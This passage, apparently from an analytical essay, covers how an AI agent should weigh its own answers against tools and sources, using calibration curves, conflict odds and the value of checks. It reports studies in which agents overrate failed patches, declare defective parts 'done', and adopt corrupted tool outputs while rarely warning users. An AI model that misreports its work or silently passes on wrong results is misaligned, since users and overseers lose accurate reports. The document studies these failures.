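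The sales agent could make this mistake at step 40 by keeping its $4.18 million figure and writing "finance table incorrect". If another of its figures conflicts with the table at step 60, the table will look like a source that has failed before. The accurate entry is "conflict, unresolved", with both figures, and it is evidence for neither the agent nor the table. The conflict becomes evidence about reliability only if the agent finds the cause, such as a batch of dropped orders or a column that includes refunds. An agent that always defers to the table and logs the conflicts as its own errors makes the same mistake in reverse.

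### Setting one's own reasoning aside

Elga's rule requires a judgement made "before thinking the question through", but the agent has usually done its thinking by the time a conflict appears, so it needs a way to set that thinking aside. Philosophers call this requirement Independence. Christensen's *Formulating Independence* shows why it is attractive and why it is hard to state.

Christensen's main example is Alicia, who learns from a reliable source that Karla was born in May if and only if Kayla wasn't, and that either Kayla or both of the twins Layla and Lola were born in May. She correctly deduces, with 99% confidence, that Karla wasn't born in May unless Layla was. Then she learns that somebody slipped her a drug that makes people reach wrong conclusions in 30% of such problems while feeling clear-headed. It seems her confidence should drop to about 70%. She shouldn't reason that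 the two facts entail her conclusion, that she reached that conclusion, and that the drug therefore had no effect on her. Every step is true except possibly the last, but the argument relies on the same reasoning that the drug may have impaired.

It is hard to say exactly what Alicia must ignore. It can't be all the evidence she reasoned from. Suppose two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads and get different answers. If one is known to be bad at sums with sevens, and the bill has three sevens, the other should take that into account, even though the digits on the bill are also the evidence for the disputed answer. Ignoring only the particular episode of reasoning isn't enough either, because Alicia would still have the two facts, which entail her conclusion, and could derive it again.

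Christensen proposes that a person judging her own reasoning should ignore the direct support that her evidence gives to the conclusion, but keep the fact that she reached it and everything she knows about how reliable she is in such circumstances. She treats herself as a measuring instrument and asks how often its readings are right. By this standard, the sales agent may use the fact that step 40 involved its first currency conversion, or that an earlier query failed twice. It may not argue that the table must be wrong because its working gives $4.18 million, and that its working is therefore good.

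Some philosophers reject the requirement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Maria Lasonen-Aarnio and Brian Weatherson hold that Alicia's kind of evidence should change what people believe about their own reasoning, but not what they believe about the original question. Declan Smithies goes further, holding that an ideally rational person would not be misled about either. The evidence entails the conclusion whether or not the reasoner was drugged. Thomas Kelly adds that Independence makes rationality too easy, because someone who reasons badly and then lowers their confidence as required seems to count as rational despite the bad reasoning. And anyone whose reasoning was in fact sound will become less accurate by discounting it.

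These objections have some force when an agent is deciding what to believe about a single problem, but much less when it is deciding what to write in a log. In *Respecting All The Evidence*, Sliwa and Horowitz describe an anaesthetist, Anton, who is choosing doses when the hospital cook confesses to feeding him mushrooms that leave doctors right only 60% of the time. (The mushrooms were really ordinary porcini, but Anton doesn't know this.) If Anton stays highly confident in each dose he picks, after a long list of patients he will count nearly all his doses as correct. Since he expected to get only 60% right, he will conclude that the mushrooms had no effect, without having checked a single dose.

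Sliwa and Horowitz want to block this without excusing bad reasoning. They propose that Anton should be 60% confident in the dose that his evidence actually supports, so a colleague who misread the same evidence and became 60% confident in the other dose would still be making a mistake. But as Roush (2017) points out in *Epistemic Self-Doubt*, the colleague can't follow this advice. She misread the evidence, so she doesn't know which dose it supports.

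### Recalibrating from a verified record

Roush offers a rule that an agent could follow. It uses a calibration curve, which gives the objective probability *y* that a claim *q* is true when the agent's confidence in it is *x*:

*y* = PR(*q* | P(*q*) = *x*)

Here P is the agent's own confidence and PR is the objective probability. Once the agent learns the curve, it should replace its confidence *x* with the matching probability *y*. Suppose that, in tests with known answers, an agent's claims were right 70% of the time when it was 90% confident and 60% of the time when it was 50% confident. For similar claims, it should then lower 90% confidence to 70% and raise 50% confidence to 60%. If it is unsure of the curve and thinks 70% and 80% are equally likely to be the right correction, it can use 75%.

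The agent's own reasoning still matters under this rule, because it determines which point on the curve applies. The rule also explains why Alicia should move to 70%, since her history with the drug shows how reliable her high confidence is. Roush derives the rule from two widely accepted assumptions, that a rational person's degrees of belief obey the laws of probability and that they match what the person believes the objective probabilities are.

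A correction based on a calibration curve is only as reliable as the outcomes used to plot the curve. An agent that scored its own answers would mark nearly all the ones it was sure of as correct, so it would see no need for a correction. Even an accurate curve can't show an agent which answers to doubt if its confidence is almost the same for right and wrong answers.

### How well agents judge their own work

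That last problem turned out to be common in coding agents. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three leading models of the time attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of substantial changes to real software. A separate agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success before the attempt, from the task and the code alone; 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through; and afterwards, from the finished patch. It could read files but couldn't run the tests.

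| Model | Tasks actually solved | Average estimate after seeing the patch | AUROC before the attempt | AUROC after seeing the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three were far too confident, and none was much better than chance at telling good patches from bad ones. Discrimination scores were slightly lower when the patch was shown, though 100 tasks are too few to show that the drop is real. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible-looking patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task was. In one case, an agent gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because the fix depended on an exact setting that it couldn't look up. After reading a tidy patch, the reviewer gave 82%, but the patch failed.

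Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through the work to 17% at the three-quarter mark, which was below its true success rate. But the estimate fell by about as much on attempts that succeeded as on attempts that failed, so the later, lower estimates were nearly as poor a guide to which attempts would succeed as the earlier, higher ones.

In the ordinary review of finished patches, agents gave at least a 70% chance of success to 72% of the patches that failed. An agent that logged a success at that threshold would log most of its failures as successes. When the researchers told agents to look for bugs instead, the share of failed patches rated that highly fell to 45%. In one example, an ordinary reviewer gave 85% to a one-line fix that added a missing field. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25% because it noticed that a later function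 would drop the field.

A stricter prompt makes an agent's approval of its own work better evidence only if it lowers the agent's confidence in bad patches more than in good ones. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered confidence by about the same amount in both, 12 percentage points for failing patches and 11 for successful ones, and recalibrating the original estimates against the true outcomes gave much better calibration. Confidence fell more for failing patches than for successful ones with Gemini 3 Pro (18 points versus 5) and Claude Opus 4.5 (16 versus 8). These differences are promising but could be due to chance.

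Asking a different model for a second opinion may not help much either, because checks by models with the same optimistic bias are far from independent. In 87% of cases, all three models made the same prediction before the attempt about whether the task would succeed, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

Part of the overconfidence may come from how the conversation labels an answer. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six small and mid-sized open models multiple-choice questions with an answer already filled in. The same answer appeared in the model's own turn in one version and in the user's turn in the other. They tested all four options for each question, so most of the answers were wrong, and measured confidence in three ways.

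On average, the models were more confident in an answer labelled as their own than in the same answer placed in the user's turn. The gap was 16 percentage points when the researchers read confidence from the probability of the word "true", 18 points when the models stated a percentage, and 27 points when they chose a phrase from "very low" to "very high". It ranged from 1.5 to 46 points across models and methods, and never reversed. Moving the answer to the user's turn also improved calibration on average, but partly because three-quarters of the answers were wrong, so anything that lowered confidence overall would help. The high share of wrong answers is harder to use as an explanation for the confidence gap, because the answers were the same in both positions.

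All 11 of the sales agent's notes that a step was done appear in its own turns. If larger models behave like these six, the agent will find those notes more convincing than if a colleague had written them, and a developer could reduce the effect by presenting the notes for review as someone else's work.

### Requiring a measurement before a claim

Letting the agent see an independent measurement before it judges its work can help far more than changing the prompt. Rodrigues, Rodrigues and G (2026), in *Done Is Not Correct*, asked four models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3.7-max) to write code for mechanical parts, such as flanges and brackets, from written specifications. Each model attempted 13 tasks three times, giving 156 attempts per set-up, and a geometry program measured every part against the specification.

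In the simplest set-up, the model wrote its code once and stated whether the part was done. In another, the surrounding program ran the code and returned the part's measurements, but not the target values. The program accepted "done" only after the model had seen measurements of its final version.

In a silent failure, the part looked valid and the agent called it done, but the part broke at least one requirement. These failures fell from 14.1% of attempts to 3.2%. Many of them came from one bracket specification that had two reasonable readings. Without that specification, the rate fell from 11.1% to 1.4%.

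Without measurements, the models in the study claimed to be done on 98 of 100 correct attempts and 55 of 56 incorrect ones. At those rates, ten such claims would not help distinguish a reliability of 0.9 from one of 0.6, the two figures compared earlier. With enforced measurement, the models made the claim on all 121 correct attempts and only 5 of 35 incorrect ones, so ten claims would favour the higher reliability by about 27 to 1. The agent still judges these successes itself, since it decides whether the measurements fit the specification, but about 12 of them would be as strong evidence as ten verified ones.

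Access to measurements alone was not enough. When Rodrigues and colleagues gave the same feedback but let agents say "done" alongside code that nobody had yet measured, only 68% of the claims were correct, compared with 96% under the strict rule. Two of the four models did these runs three months later than the others, so the comparison is imperfect. Under the strict rule, stated confidence also became more informative for three of the models. Qwen3.7-max still stated 100% confidence whatever the outcome, even though its claims became more accurate.

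An agent can also read a measurement correctly and still misjudge it. DeepSeek V3.2 made a bushing whose hole should have been 30 mm deep but stopped at 15 mm. The agent noted that the hole was half the required depth, then declared the part done with 60% confidence. Where a program can compare the measurement with the requirement, the log should record the result of that comparison.

### Successes reached with a tool's help

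Verifying an answer shows that it was right, but not how much the agent's own reasoning contributed. In the study of mechanical parts, agents succeeded on 64.1% of attempts without measurements and 77.6% with enforced measurement. The higher rate describes the model and the geometry program working together. An agent that expected the same rate without the program would overestimate itself by 13.5 percentage points. The error would be larger for DeepSeek V3.2, which went from 36% to 54%.

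The effect on the odds can be large. Suppose again that the agent's unaided reliability is either 0.9 or 0.6, but a tool now corrects 80% of its errors and never spoils a right answer. Together they succeed 98% of the time if the agent's reliability is 0.9, and 92% if it is 0.6. Ten verified successes then favour the higher reliability by (0.98/0.92)¹⁰, or about 1.9 to 1, compared with 58 to 1 without the tool. If the tool supplies the answer and the agent only copies it, the successes are no evidence of how well the agent itself reasons.

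In this example, a failure is as informative as it would be without the tool. The pair fails 2% of the time in the first case and 8% in the second, so one failure still favours the lower reliability by 4 to 1. A failure is weaker evidence if the tool can introduce its own errors, because a wrong total might then come from a bad table instead of bad reasoning.

An agent can separate its own contribution from a tool's by writing down its answer before it sees the tool's. The sales agent happened to do this at step 40, when it calculated $4.18 million and only then queried the finance table. If an audit later confirms the figure, it will count as a verified success for the agent's own reasoning. The same audit would be much weaker evidence about that reasoning if the agent had looked at the table first and then produced a matching total.

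## How to weigh one's own answer against a source, and when to check

A verified record gives the agent an estimate of its own reliability, but to resolve a conflict with a source, it also needs an estimate of the source's reliability. Let *s* be the chance that the agent's answer is right and *r* the chance that the source's is, both judged before the agent compares the two answers. Suppose for now that the question has only two possible answers, such as whether a payment has cleared, and that the agent and the source err independently.

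If the answers differ, exactly one is right. The agent is right and the source wrong with probability *s*(1 − *r*), and the reverse happens with probability (1 − *s*)*r*. The odds that the agent is right are therefore

*s*(1 − *r*) / ((1 − *s*)*r*)

The odds are even when *s* = *r*, so with no other evidence the agent should choose between its own answer and the source's by siding with whichever of them is more reliable. The table applies the formula to a source that is right 90% of the time, using the two agents from the earlier calculation of what ten successes are worth.

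| Agent's prior | Verified successes | *s* | Chance that the agent is right in a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth 100 trials at 80% | 0 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Worth 100 trials at 80% | 10 | 0.818 | 0.33 |
| Uniform | 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Uniform | 10 | 0.917 | 0.55 |

The same ten successes reverse the decision of the agent with the uniform prior but not that of the other agent. The agent that switches estimates its general reliability at 92%, but it is still only 55% sure of this answer because a conflict with a good source is strong evidence of a mistake.

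*s* should be the estimate for the item at hand. For the sales agent's currency conversion, that estimate was 70% before the streak and 75% after it. If the finance table is right 90% of the time, the streak raises the chance that the agent is right rather than the table from 21% to 25%, so the agent should still prefer the table's figure.

### When many answers are possible

A revenue figure can take many values, so the agent and the table can disagree and both be wrong. If every wrong value is equally likely, the extra alternatives don't change the odds between the two stated figures, because they make each side's particular mistake less likely by the same factor. But they do add some probability that neither figure is right. With *s* = 0.75, *r* = 0.9 and a very large number of possible figures, the probability is 23% that the agent is right, 69% that the table is right, and 8% that neither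 is.

Agreement between independent sources is much stronger evidence when there are many possible false values. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, calculate that two independent sources with error rate ε give the same false value with probability ε²/*n*, where *n* is the number of possible false values. At an error rate of 10%, this is 1 in 100 if there is one possible false value and 1 in 10,000 if there are 100.

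Real errors usually favour some values over others, and that can change the odds in a conflict too. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, give the general Bayesian rule. When a source reports a value, the log-odds of that value against some other answer should rise by

log(*r* / (1 − *r*)) − log ν

where ν is the chance that the source would report this particular value if it were wrong and the other answer were true. A report counts for less if it is just what the source's usual mistake would produce.

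Suppose half of the finance table's errors come from counting refunded orders as sales, and the agent discovers that the northern region's refunds total exactly $430,000. If the agent's figure is right, a faulty table had a 50% chance of showing $4.61 million. If the table is right, the agent's own mistake could have produced many figures, and perhaps only 1% of such mistakes would have led to $4.18 million. The odds for the agent then rise from 1 to 3 against to about 17 to 1 in favour. (This fails if the agent might have wrongly subtracted the refunds itself, because that mistake would leave the same gap.)

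### When the agent and the source share errors

If the agent and the finance table both read an export that had lost the same orders, both figures will be too low. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express this with the correlation *c* between two parties' errors. If their error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the chance that both are wrong is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *c*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

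If one party is wrong 10% of the time and another 5%, and their errors are independent, both are wrong 0.5% of the time. If the more accurate party is wrong only when the other is too, both are wrong 5% of the time, ten times as often, though neither has become less accurate.

If *j* is the chance that both are wrong, then on a question with two possible answers, the odds that the agent is right in a conflict are (1 − *r* − *j*) / (1 − *s* − *j*). Raising *j* subtracts the same amount from the numerator and denominator, which favours whichever of the two is more reliable. With *s* = 0.818 and *r* = 0.9, raising the correlation between their errors from 0 to 0.25 lowers the agent's chance of being right in a conflict from 33% to 28%. The effect is proportionally larger when the two agree, as the chance that their shared answer is wrong rises from 2.4% to 5.8%.

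A correlation of 0.25 is realistic when the source is another language model. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge whether the same claims were true, and found a correlation of about 0.25 between the written verdicts of pairs of models. They also tested whether models from different developers make better partners, using verdicts read from the models' internal activations. With one of their two methods, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other method, that share rose slightly. A partner's accuracy mattered at least as much as its family.

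Models also often share errors on multiple-choice tests. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so agreement between better models isn't necessarily more trustworthy. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs of shared errors even among confident answers from different companies' models, though on only 46 questions.

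An agent can look for shared errors in answers that someone later verifies. Dong and colleagues point out that two sources that give the same true value may both be right, but independent sources rarely give the same false one. Suppose each source is wrong 10% of the time, there are 100 possible false values, and a copying source copies 80% of its entries. A shared false value is then about 800 times as likely if one source copies the other as if they are independent, while a shared true value is only 1.09 times as likely. If an audit shows that the agent and the finance table once gave the same wrong total to the dollar, the agent should suspect a common cause and count each later agreement as little more than one opinion.

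### When the source has a record too

The source may be building up verified successes at the same time as the agent. The agent can estimate *r* with the same beta model it uses for *s*. If its uncertainties about the two reliabilities are independent, it needs only their means to weigh its answer against the source's in a single conflict.

For instance, a uniform prior and eight verified entries with no errors give the finance table an estimated reliability of 9/10. Suppose the table and the agent then each add ten more verified successes. The table's estimate rises to 19/20. The estimate for the agent with the stronger prior, which already had ten successes, rises from 0.818 to 0.833. That agent's chance of being right when it conflicts with the table falls from 33% to 21%, even though its own record has improved. For the agent with the uniform prior, the chance falls from 55% to 52.5%.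 An agent that logged its own successes but not the table's would trust its own answer more in both cases.

Past conflicts whose causes the agent has found are even more direct evidence, because they show whether the agent or the source tends to be right when the two disagree. A source may be right on 90% of all entries but on few of those where a careful agent gets a different figure. Resolved conflicts would show this. They would also reflect any correlation between the agent's errors and the source's, so the agent wouldn't have to estimate it.

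### Why a conflict needs a prior

Pham and Tran (2026) argue in *Don't Pick a Winner* that no fixed rule, such as "always follow the retrieved document" or "trust your own answer when you feel sure", can replace these estimates and work well in every deployment, because the right choice depends on how often the source is right in that deployment. They call this share π and score a correct answer as +1, a wrong one as −1 and an abstention as 0.

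If a rule ignores π, the probability that the source is right, its average score changes linearly with π, from its average when the source is wrong to its average when the source is right. The best achievable score follows a convex curve that never lies below any of these lines. For an agent that is right 81.8% of the time on its own, always keeping its answer scores 0.64 regardless of π. Always following the source scores 2π − 1, which is 0.80 when π is 90% and 0.20 when π is 60%. An agent that knows π can pick the better policy in each deployment. This argument assumes that deployments differ only in π, so wrong documents, for example, must be equally convincing in all of them.

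The size of a disagreement is a poor substitute for a prior about which side is right. AdaCAD, a method for generating answers from retrieved text, gives the text more weight the more it changes the model's predictions. Pham and Tran tested this on GRACE, a benchmark that asks the same question with right and wrong background facts. When the facts were wrong, the average weight AdaCAD gave them with Llama-3.1-8B was 0.375 if the model knew the right answer and 0.367 if it didn't, a difference well within chance. On the 267 cases where the facts were wrong but the model could answer correctly alone, AdaCAD gave a wrong answer 70% of the time, compared with 20% for the same model reading the facts without AdaCAD. The size of the $430,000 gap likewise shows that something is wrong, but it doesn't favour either figure unless the agent can connect it to a mistake that one side is more likely to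 make, as in the refund example.

Pham and Tran built a system that estimates confidence in what the model knows and lets the user set π, the prior probability that the context is right. With π set to the true share of right contexts, the system beat the best fixed method by up to 26 points on GRACE and was never significantly worse. These conditions were favourable, since GRACE was also the development data and users rarely know the true share. On a separate test where 89% of documents had been altered, the Llama version scored −29, while a method that ignored the documents and often abstained scored −9.5. The system's confidence was badly calibrated on this new material. On legal questions where the model was wrong 60% of the time, the Qwen version scored below a plain reader model. A prior improves the decision only if the agent's other estimates are reasonably accurate. If the source's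 reliability is stable and a fixed rule suits it, using that rule instead sacrifices little accuracy.

### Break-even trust

The formula so far assumes that the agent weighs both answers correctly. Real models can lose a right answer after reading a wrong one, so an agent may also need to decide whether to consult a source at all. Feng, Huang and Poria (2026), in *BaRe-Mem*, which describes a memory of how reliable a model and its advisers are, derive a threshold for this decision from four quantities:

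- *T* is the estimated chance that the most reliable available adviser is right.
- κ is the model's accuracy without help.
- ρ is its accuracy when it consults trustworthy evidence.
- δ is how far its accuracy drops below κ when it consults unreliable evidence.

The expected accuracy with consultation is *T*ρ + (1 − *T*)(κ − δ). Setting this equal to κ gives the break-even trust:

*T*\* = δ / (ρ + δ − κ)

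If δ is positive and ρ is greater than κ, the model should consult only when *T* is at least *T*\*. At *T*\*, the expected gain from good advice, *T*(ρ − κ), equals the expected loss from bad advice, (1 − *T*)δ. A more capable model gains less from good advice because it would have got more of those answers right anyway. If bad advice still does the same damage, the advice has to be good more often for consulting to be worthwhile.

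Suppose good advice brings a model's accuracy to ρ = 0.95 and bad advice lowers it by δ = 0.20. A model with an unaided accuracy (κ) of 0.70 then needs an adviser that is right at least 44% of the time. That threshold rises to 57% when κ is 0.80 and to 80% when κ is 0.90. The model should never consult if κ exceeds ρ, because even trustworthy advice would lower its accuracy, and it should always consult if good advice helps and bad advice does no harm.

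Kawada and Kellis derived the same threshold in different notation and estimated it for nine models on arithmetic problems, where the source's wrong answers were all near misses. On problems that a model solved only 10% of the time, the threshold was below zero for eight of the nine, so even a source that was always wrong would have helped, perhaps because a near miss narrows down where to look. The threshold rose with unaided accuracy, and for four models it passed 1 before accuracy reached 80%. Beyond that point, even a source that was always right would have lowered accuracy. For every model, a source with any fixed reliability between 0 and 0.95 helped at some levels of difficulty and harmed at others.

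A perfect Bayesian reasoner would not need a threshold, because free information can't lower its expected accuracy. It would discount a poor source instead of avoiding it. Break-even trust thus guards against an agent's tendency to misuse advice, and better training could lower this threshold by reducing δ.

### Checking as a purchase

An agent that can check doesn't have to settle a conflict from reliabilities alone. Suppose an error costs 10, *s* is 0.818 and *r* is 0.9, with two possible answers and independent errors. In a conflict, the agent should side with the source, which leaves a one-in-three chance of being wrong and an expected loss of 3.3. A perfect check would remove that loss, so it is worth up to 3.3. If the agent and the source agree, the chance that both are wrong is

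(0.182 × 0.1) / (0.182 × 0.1 + 0.818 × 0.9) ≈ 0.024

and a perfect check is worth only about 0.24. If a check costs 1, the agent should buy it in a conflict and skip it when the two agree. Conflicts arise on about 25% of questions, so this policy costs 0.25 per question in checks and 0.18 in remaining errors. Always following the source without checking would cost 1.0.

Shared errors shift the value of checking from conflicts to agreements:

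| Correlation between errors | Share of questions in conflict | Value of a perfect check in a conflict | Value of a perfect check on agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 3.3 | 0.24 |
| 0.25 | 19% | 2.8 | 0.58 |
| 0.50 | 13% | 1.8 | 0.87 |
| 0.71 (the maximum) | 8% | 0 | 1.1 |

In the last row, the source is wrong only when the agent is wrong too. The agent can safely defer to the source whenever they disagree, and all the remaining errors are in answers they agree on. An agent that checks only when it sees a disagreement would catch none of them.

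In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) study a puzzle in which an agent looks for a prize in one of several boxes. Each box it checks multiplies its final reward by a factor γ below 1. With two boxes, the agent should guess without checking only if its probability for one box is above γ. In the conflict above, the source is right with probability two-thirds, so checking is worthwhile unless it reduces the reward by more than a third. Even a small model could follow a good policy in this puzzle when its prompt stated the probabilities. In more realistic question-answering and coding tasks, agents made better trade-offs when given explicit estimates than when they had to infer them.

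A check is useful only if its result could change what the agent does. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, give the example of a shipping address that an agent stored 60 days ago with a recorded confidence of 0.72. The need to check the address depends on whether the agent is about to send routine documents or a valuable item, even though the memory is the same. They prove that, when a check is imperfect but not too burdensome, the best action changes from proceeding to checking to declining as the harm from an error increases.

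Suppose the chance of a wrong address really is 28%, a check costs 0.5 and is right 95% of the time, and not shipping costs 5. The agent should ship without checking if an error would cost less than about 7.6, and check first if it would cost between 7.6 and about 214. Above that, it should decline to ship without checking, because even a confirmed address would have a 2% chance of being wrong, and that risk makes checking first cost more on average than not shipping.

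In one simulated environment, a system that chose checks this way spent 34% less on checking than a fixed policy given the same information. By the study's main safety measure, neither approved any harmful actions, though both often declined to act.

Many current models buy checks that aren't worth their price. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) gave seven models 324 simulated collaborations in which known probabilities and costs determined the best choice at each point. In 32 of these, the best first move was to skip testing, but Claude Sonnet 5 bought a test in 29 of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. Across all the models, 61 of the 108 unnecessary tests would have been useless even if they were free, because no result would have improved a later decision. In another case, six models paid 0.30 for a test that lowered later costs by only 0.046. Claude Haiku 4.5 also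 made the opposite error, skipping 8 of 42 worthwhile tests. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 97% of the collaborations, so a strong model can do the task when it knows the probabilities and costs.

A check can also help on later steps. In another of Chu and Huang's scenarios, an agent could reserve routes from two advisers or rely on just one. Reserving both had a slightly lower initial cost (1.837 against 1.860), but revealed only whether at least one route had worked. Relying on one adviser showed whether that adviser was any good, and lowered the expected total cost from 9.282 to 8.681. Similarly, if the sales agent finds out why its figure differs from the finance table's, it will know better which to trust at step 60. The 3.3 calculated above doesn't include this benefit.

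### Why a streak rarely replaces a cheap check

With a uniform prior, an agent that has had *n* verified successes and no failures puts the chance of an error on its next step at 1/(*n* + 2). If an error is 1,000 times as bad as having to run a perfect check, checking is worthwhile until the streak reaches 998. After 28 successes, the expected loss from skipping the check is about 33 times what skipping it saves. The agent with a prior equivalent to 100 trials at 80% success would need 19,900 successes in a row to reach the same point, because its prior includes 20 failures.

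An agent needs a longer streak to justify skipping a check when a source contradicts its answer. If the source is right 90% of the time, the agent with the uniform prior has a 9/(*n* + 10) chance of being wrong if it keeps its own answer after *n* successes. It would need nearly 9,000 successes before it could reasonably keep that answer without checking. After a streak that long, the assumptions behind the calculation matter more than the count, because even a small chance that this step is harder than the earlier ones, or that something has changed since then, would justify the check.

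Irreversible steps differ mainly in how much harm an error does. If the agent miscalculates a subtotal in a draft, it may be able to fix it later with a few queries, but if it mistakenly sends a payment or deletes the only copy of a table, the full loss is immediate. The agent could have undone most of the steps in a typical streak, so even a long streak may contain little evidence about the step where an error would do the most harm.

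Some checks take little effort. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested a program that inspects shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer, before an agent runs them. Over 9,930 commands, it caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and wrongly flagged 10% of the valid ones. The simplest checks, for correct syntax and for whether the named program exists, caught half of the errors with no false alarms. Checks like these don't establish whether a valid command is the right one, so they reduce the risk of an irreversible step but don't remove it.

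Given the sales agent's streak, there is about a 31% chance that the finance table's figure is wrong. If two more queries would show whether it is, they are worth running whenever an error would be worse than having to run about 6.5 extra queries.

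## How current agents weigh tools against their own answers

An agent has some default way of settling conflicts between its own answer and a source's, and a streak of successes would have to shift that default. Researchers can measure this no-history baseline by giving a model one item at a time with nothing earlier in its context. Most such experiments find that once an agent has read a source's answer, it tends to use it, even when it could have answered correctly alone.

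### Wrong answers from search, sub-agents and code

Yang and colleagues tested 14 models with three tools whose outputs they had corrupted. For web search, agents wrote their own queries to answer 418 factual questions, and another model rewrote the results to support a wrong answer chosen in advance. For the sub-agent, agents summarised papers and novels from its five-sentence summaries, which contained a false claim, such as that the Transformer (the design behind most language models) uses convolution instead of attention. For the code executor, agents evaluated 300 arithmetic expressions, and the surrounding program multiplied every number in the output by a fixed factor and reversed its sign on half of the problems.

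The adoption rate is how often the wrong content ended up in the agent's final answer. The override rate is the adoption rate on items that the same model got right in at least two of three runs without the tool.

| Tool and type of error | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Search: a plausible wrong answer | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Search: an invented name or absurd number | 36.9% | 26.8% |
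| Search: the answer to a different question | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| Sub-agent: a main claim replaced by a false one | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Sub-agent: a false claim added | 27.3% | 19.9% |
| Code executor: wrong by a factor of up to 2 | 35.5% | 33.5% |
| Code executor: wrong by a factor of 2 to 101 | 24.5% | 22.7% |

Models varied widely around these averages. With plausible search errors, the override rate ranged from 21% for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 76% for GPT-5.4-nano. Resistance to one tool didn't carry over to another. The code executor overrode only 5% of Muse Glimmer-30B's correct answers, but search overrode 59%. All 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II, a monkey that never reached orbit, after reading the altered results.

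In a smaller test, four leading models (Grok 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5) answered 90 of the search questions. They adopted the plausible wrong answer in 49% to 59% of cases and abandoned 33% to 40% of their correct answers. With one run per question, the test is too small to rank the models. For example, the 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 5's override rate runs from 14% to 55%.

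Tool errors did more damage when agents relied on tools for more of the work. In one test, seven models answered questions about long documents using a report from a sub-agent that had read the text, and one false sentence in the report overrode 92% of correct answers. When six models had to look up a fact and then calculate with it, corrupting both tools cut their accuracy from over 98% to between 20% and 26%.

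A high override rate doesn't by itself show that an agent trusts its tools too much. The tools in these runs were always wrong, but a sensible policy depends on how often tools are normally right. The models solved 85% of the arithmetic problems alone. If a code executor is normally right 99% of the time, then by the conflict formula from the previous section, a model that disagrees with it has only about a 6% chance of being right. On reliability alone, the model should accept the executor's answer.

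Adopting an answer is harder to defend when the answer itself is clearly wrong. One altered search result gave "11" as the German chancellor, and agents adopted unrelated answers like this in more than a tenth of runs. Agents could also have used a rough estimate to catch a multiplication result that was off by a factor of 50.

Agents also rarely told the user about a conflict. Across search and code, only 4.2% of the final answers that contained wrong content included a warning. Muse Glimmer-30B gave most of those warnings, and the rate without it was 1.5%. Yet when two Qwen reasoning models adopted a wrong output from the code executor, the correct value appeared in their reasoning in 73% and 64% of cases.

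For arithmetic, how often models adopted a wrong answer depended heavily on how it reached them. Six models adopted 40% of wrong outputs from the code executor, but only 2% when the user supplied the same outputs and 4% when they appeared under a context heading. A model told to use an executor may never work out its own answer, which would leave it nothing to compare the output with. For search, the adoption rate was at least 75% in all three cases.

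The set-up also affects how models treat documents. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, gave five models a sentence stating a wrong answer to a factual question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models had already given their own answer, those rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%, and all five models resisted more when the fact was well known. Telling models to use their own knowledge cut how often they followed the sentence to between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model. Measured self-trust therefore depends on the set-up, so a test of whether a streak of successes changes it must keep the rest of the set-up fixed.

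### The evidence-integration law

Kawada and Kellis measured how much a model's initial answer still counts after a source proposes another. Let *q*(*y*) be the probability that the model gives to answer *y* before any message arrives, and *p*(*y*) the probability afterwards. Their evidence-integration law is

*p*(*y*) ∝ *q*(*y*)ʷ × exp(φ(*y*))

The exponent *w* is the prior weight, which they write as 1 + *a*. The term φ is the push from the message, which is zero for every answer except the proposed one, *v*. Comparing *v* with the model's own answer *y* gives

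log(*p*(*v*) / *p*(*y*)) = *w* × log(*q*(*v*) / *q*(*y*)) + φ(*v*)

A Bayesian reasoner has a prior weight of one, so its initial odds count in full. A reasoner with a weight below one moves its initial odds towards 1:1 before taking the message into account, and a reasoner with a weight of zero discards them.

Suppose an agent starts with odds of 99 to 1 for its own figure over the source's, and the message favours the source's figure by 9 to 1. The two odds combine as follows:

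| Prior weight | Odds for the agent's figure afterwards | Probability of the agent's figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 to 1 | 92% |
| 0.65 | 2.2 to 1 | 69% |
| 0.4 | 0.7 to 1 | 41% |
| 0.2 | 0.28 to 1 | 22% |

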